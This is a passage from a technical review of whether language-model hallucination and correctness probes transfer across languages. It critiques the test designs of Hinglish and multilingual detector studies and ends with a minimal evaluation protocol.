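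Alignment makes more sense when a developer has the English probe but not its training data, or wants to reuse one map for many probes. The choice of probe then matters. Alpman and Altun found that difference-of-means probes usually transferred better than logistic regression probes. On unsafe prompts, for example, their AUROC was 0.97 instead of 0.91. Logistic regression can give large weights to directions in which activations vary little, and those directions matched poorly between models.

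Even then, a few labels may be enough to replace alignment. In Alpman and Altun's experiments, a transferred probe was worth no more than 4 labelled examples for unsafe prompts, 21 for truthfulness and 57 for the difficulty of mathematics problems. Adding a few labels to a transferred probe clearly helped on only one of four tasks. These results are for transfer between models, and the numbers for languages may differ.

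For correctness probes, it is hard to avoid labelling some target-language answers, because only those answers show where the model's knowledge differs between languages. If the English probe already ranks them well, refitting its constant term is enough; otherwise, training on them is better.

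## How test design can inflate or hide transfer

How researchers collect, label and split test questions can change measured transfer by more than most gaps between languages. Two 2026 studies report very high scores outside English, and in both, the test design could explain part of the result.

### Probes tested on Hinglish

Singh tested whether probes trained on plain Hindi or plain English work on Hinglish, the mixture of the two that many people in India type. Singh had no access to natural Hinglish question-answering data, so made some from 2,242 Hindi items, each with a passage, a question and a reference answer. Singh kept the Hindi grammar and aimed to replace 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English words from a bilingual dictionary. Three models answered the Hindi and Hinglish items and 1,190 English ones.

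Singh trained each probe on all the Hindi or all the English data, at the layer that had worked best in that language. The table gives AUROC. The scores for training and testing on the same language come from cross-validation.

| Model and token position | English to English | English to Hinglish | Hindi to Hinglish | Hinglish to Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, last query token | 0.769 | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
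| Llama 3.1 8B, last answer token | 0.811 | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.949 |
| Mistral 7B, last query token | 0.755 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.893 |
| Mistral 7B, last answer token | 0.894 | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, last query token | 0.771 | 0.876 | 0.943 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, last answer token | 0.837 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.981 |

On Hinglish, the Hindi-trained probes scored 0.01 higher on average than the in-language probes, and the English-trained probes scored 0.03 lower. Singh concludes that the signal remains when the two languages are mixed, and suggests that Hindi transfers better because the Hinglish items keep Hindi grammar and most of the Hindi words.

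A simpler explanation for the advantage of Hindi is that every Hinglish test item is an edited copy of an item in the Hindi training set. Suppose a model answers 20 items faithfully in each version and 15 of them are the same. A detector that matched each Hinglish item to its Hindi original and repeated the Hindi label would have an AUROC of 0.87 on Hinglish, but it would be useless on a new question. The Hinglish-trained probes could not benefit from this overlap, because cross-validation kept the test items out of their training data, and the Hindi-trained probes beat them in four of the six cases.

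The English training set overlaps less, with counterparts for at most 1,190 of the 2,242 Hinglish items (53%). This difference in overlap could favour Hindi even if grammar had no effect. Scoring the English-trained probes separately on the Hinglish items with and without an English counterpart would partly test this, using Singh's existing data.

### Very few faithful answers

Mistral gave 17 faithful answers to the 2,242 Hindi questions and at most 22 to the Hinglish ones. Each faithful answer therefore determines about a twentieth of the Hinglish AUROC, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle would lower the score by more than 0.02. With 20 faithful answers, the standard error is roughly 0.04 for the score of 0.939 and 0.015 for the score of 0.991.

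Qwen gave about 130 faithful Hinglish answers and Llama about 550, which makes their scores steadier than Mistral's. Hindi-trained probes also did better in those models, so chance in the Mistral results can't explain the advantage.

Singh warns that the imbalance may make the scores too optimistic as well as noisy. Choosing the best of 33 layers by a noisy score tends to select one that scored high partly by chance, though imbalance alone does not raise the expected AUROC. A high AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is when one class is this rare. For example, if a detector accepted 18 of 20 faithful answers and 5% of the 2,222 unfaithful ones (111 answers), only 14% of the answers it accepted would be faithful.

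### Labels that depend on the language of the answer

Mistral was faithful on 60.9% of the English questions and under 1% of the Hindi ones, although the passage contains the answer in both cases. Part of that drop may come from the labels. Singh compared each answer with the reference by word overlap:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Singh counts an answer as faithful if its F1 is at least 0.5. A correct answer in English shares no words with a Hindi reference, so it scores 0. The instructions to the models were in English and did not specify an answer language, and Singh does not report which languages the models used. For the Hinglish items, Singh describes replacing words in the passages and questions but not in the references, so a model that copied an English word from a Hinglish passage could also lose credit.

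If many correct answers were in English, a probe could score well by detecting the answer's language. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions in English, all marked unfaithful, and 5% in Hindi, half of them marked faithful. A detector that recognised only Hindi script would have an AUROC of 0.99.

The English-trained probes are unlikely to have learned this cue, since the answers in their training data were presumably all in English, but they may have used a related one, the type of question. Dates and quantities written in digits can match the reference whatever language the model answers in. If most other correct answers were marked wrong, the type of question would predict the label much better in Hinglish than in English. That would explain why all six English-trained probes scored higher on Hinglish than on English, by 0.05 to 0.16. It would also fit Singh's finding that AUROC levels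 off within the first few layers, since the type of question is probably easy to detect there.

Singh offers another explanation for the high scores in Hindi and Hinglish: the internal states behind right and wrong answers lie further apart in languages the models handle badly. The published results don't show which explanation is correct. Bilingual speakers could relabel a few hundred answers by meaning, and a classifier given only the answer's script and whether it contains digits would show how much of the scores the shortcut could explain.

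Word-overlap labels have inflated scores in English too. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used the same versions of Llama and Mistral as Singh to compare labels from ROUGE-L, an overlap score based on the longest shared sequence of words, with labels from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On 200 Mistral answers, chosen to include many that the two methods labelled differently, agreement with human annotators was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The average AUROC of semantic entropy on Mistral was 0.782 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.712 with the judge's labels. EigenScore, which measures how much hidden states vary across sampled answers, fell from 0.817 to 0.656. Long answers have low overlap even when they are right, so any detector that responds to length scores higher with overlap labels. A trained probe can learn the same pattern from its labels, although none of the detectors here was a trained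 probe.

Singh acknowledges that word overlap penalises correct paraphrases, but expects the errors to be similar in all three languages. However, an error caused by answering in English cannot occur on the English questions. Singh's other main caveats are that the study covers one language pair and that word replacement does not reproduce the irregular switching and spelling of natural Hinglish. People also often type Hinglish in Latin letters, whereas Singh's items keep the Hindi script. *COMI-LINGUA* (Sheth, Beniwal and Singh, 2025) provides expert-annotated Hinglish text for tasks such as translation and recognising names, but a test of faithfulness also needs questions with reference answers.

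### A detector with an AUROC above 0.98

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, built a much more complicated detector. It summarises the hidden states at 32 layers with statistics such as their length, spread and extreme values, and adds features of the next-token probabilities. A transformer network turns these numbers into new features. The researchers train five copies of the network, each on four fifths of the training data, and use each copy to compute features for the remaining fifth. Six other classifiers make predictions from those features, and a logistic regression combines the predictions. This method, called stacking, keeps the later classifiers from relying on examples that the network has memorised.

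The data came from HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, and from TriviaQA, for which Gemma 2 2B wrote a wrong answer to pair with each reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated everything into French, Bangla and Amharic, and each translation kept the label of its English original.

| Language | HaluEval, Mistral 7B | HaluEval, Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | TriviaQA, Llama 2 7B |
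|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| French | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.949 |
| Bangla | 0.891 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| Amharic | 0.785 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.734 |

Alvi and colleagues present these scores as cross-lingual generalisation, but they don't say which languages the detector was trained on. If they trained it on English alone, the scores measure zero-shot transfer, which is how Singh describes the study. If they trained a separate detector for each language, the scores don't measure transfer. If they trained one detector on all four languages, the same question could have appeared in the training data in English and in the test data in French. The statement that the method needs no "language-specific fine-tuning" doesn't settle which they did, because it may refer only to the language model, whose weights never change.

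The detector, like the one Alansari and colleagues built, uses summary statistics of the hidden states instead of the states themselves, so even a clear zero-shot result would provide little evidence about a shared truth direction.

### Supplied answers and the model's own errors

Mistral and Llama did not write the answers in the *MULTIHALUDET* data, so the labels are the same for both models and in every language. The scores measure how well activations separate correct supplied answers from incorrect ones. They can't show whether the detector would catch the mistakes Mistral itself makes in Amharic.

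The difference between supplied and generated answers matters in English. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a small test with Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. They also computed the difference-of-means direction from supplied answers, a simpler probe that averaged 0.83 on such answers in their main experiments. That direction scored 0.477 on 817 answers the model had generated, and it was almost perpendicular to the direction computed from those answers. The test covered only one model and one dataset, but it shows that a high score on supplied answers does not guarantee that a probe will detect a model's own errors.

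Supplied answers can also differ in style. In the TriviaQA data, the right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from Gemma, so a detector could raise its score by recognising the source. Similar cues may exist in HaluEval. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reached 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval's question-answering part with a linear probe on one layer, so a score of 0.98 does not require a stacked detector. (Singh cites this study as a precedent for word-overlap labels, but Aiersilan used the labels supplied with the benchmarks.) Aiersilan also got 0.87 to 0.94 from how widely the last token's attention was spread in the first layer, and attributes this to attention concentrating on the evidence when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done little processing, so surface differences between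 the answers seem at least as likely an explanation.

Length is one possible explanation, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues found that length alone scored 0.61 on HaluEval's dialogues, while a linear probe scored 0.96.

To check the translations, Alvi and colleagues sampled 100 items per language from each dataset, 600 in total. They found 96% accurate and had the rest regenerated. They do not give the error rate by language. If all 24 or so faulty items were in Amharic, the rate there would be about 12%. They checked the French and Amharic items by translating them back into English, which can miss errors because a good translator may turn a clumsy Amharic sentence into a sensible English one.

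The lower Amharic scores may therefore partly reflect bad translations, as well as the models' weak Amharic. Truncation is a third possible cause. Alvi and colleagues cut prompts at a fixed number of tokens, and tokenizers usually split Amharic into far more tokens than English. If long prompts lost their endings, the detector would not have received some of the answers.

### Which way each problem biases the result

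Overlap between training and test data can raise or lower a probe's score. A translated copy usually has the same label as the original, so a probe that memorised one in training will tend to label the other correctly. In HaluEval and the adapted TriviaQA, each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. If a random split puts one version in training and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised the question will tend to give the test version the training version's label, which is wrong.

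Exact repeats between training and test data raise scores most. Aiersilan's set of 400 simple statements draws on 78 facts, each giving one true and one false item, so it must repeat some of those 156 items. Probes scored at least 0.998 on it. The remedy is to assign each fact to training or testing before making any versions of it, as Ahmad and colleagues did by splitting their data by claim.

Pooling the test answers of several languages creates another shortcut. Llama answered 86.4% of Singh's English questions faithfully and 24.2% of the Hindi ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, a detector that only recognised English would have an AUROC of 0.81 overall but 0.5 within each language. Singh avoided this by reporting each language separately. The labels in *MULTIHALUDET* are balanced in every language, so recognising the language would not help there.

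The choice of layer can bias both the transfer score and the in-language score it is compared with. Picking the layer that does best on the target-language test set inflates transfer. Singh avoided that, but reported the in-language score at the layer that scored highest in the same cross-validation, which makes that score slightly too high and transfer look slightly worse. Lee and colleagues measured this kind of bias by choosing layers on separate inner splits of the training data. The bias was at most 0.010 with thousands of examples, but it would be larger with 20 faithful answers.

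Random label errors lower a probe's AUROC, but errors that correlate with something the probe detects can raise it. Checking labels in English gives little evidence of their accuracy in other languages. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) labelled an answer correct if it contained the reference, and this rule was right for 98 of 100 English answers. One of the two mistakes was an answer that only repeated the question, which contained an accepted reference. But Kyriakou and colleagues used a judge that recognised a much smaller share of the correct answers in Japanese than in English.

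| Problem | Likely effect on measured transfer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same label in training and test | inflates | split by fact or passage, across all languages |
| Right and wrong answers to one question on opposite sides | hides | the same split |
| Random judging errors in the target language | hides | native speakers check a sample |
| Judging errors linked to script, length or answer type | inflates | label by meaning, and test a classifier that sees only those features |
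| Translation errors that change the label | hides | native speakers check each language, with separate error rates |
| Layer chosen on the target test set | inflates | choose it on source-language development data |
| Layer chosen on the test set for the in-language probe only | hides | choose it on separate development data |
| One AUROC for several languages | either | report each language separately |

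To control for length, *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and correct answers by length until length alone scored between 0.500 and 0.530. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reported AUROC separately for short and long answers. Splitting the data this way needs a large test set. Its detector scored 0.865 on the longest answers, but with only 31 of them, the margin was ±0.08.

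### A minimal protocol

A test of whether an English correctness probe works in another language needs at least these steps:

1. Assign facts and passages to training, development and test sets first. Keep every translation, paraphrase and mixed-language version of an item in the same set.
2. Let the model write its own answers in each language. Say which language it should answer in, and record the language, script and length of each answer.
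3. Judge answers by meaning, and count correct answers in the wrong language separately. Have native speakers check at least 100 answers per language, including both accepted and rejected ones.
4. Choose the layer and all other settings of the English probe on English development data. Train the in-language probe on the same number of examples, and choose its settings on its own development data.
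5. Test both probes on the same target-language answers, and test the English probe on the English versions of the same questions.
6. Report AUROC and calibration for each language, with confidence intervals and the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 250 of each, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02.
7. Compare the probe with the model's sequence likelihood and with a classifier that sees only length, script and question type.
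8. Retrain the probe on random labels, giving all versions of a question the same label. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that versions of the same question are in both the training and test sets. Shuffling each item's label independently would miss this.
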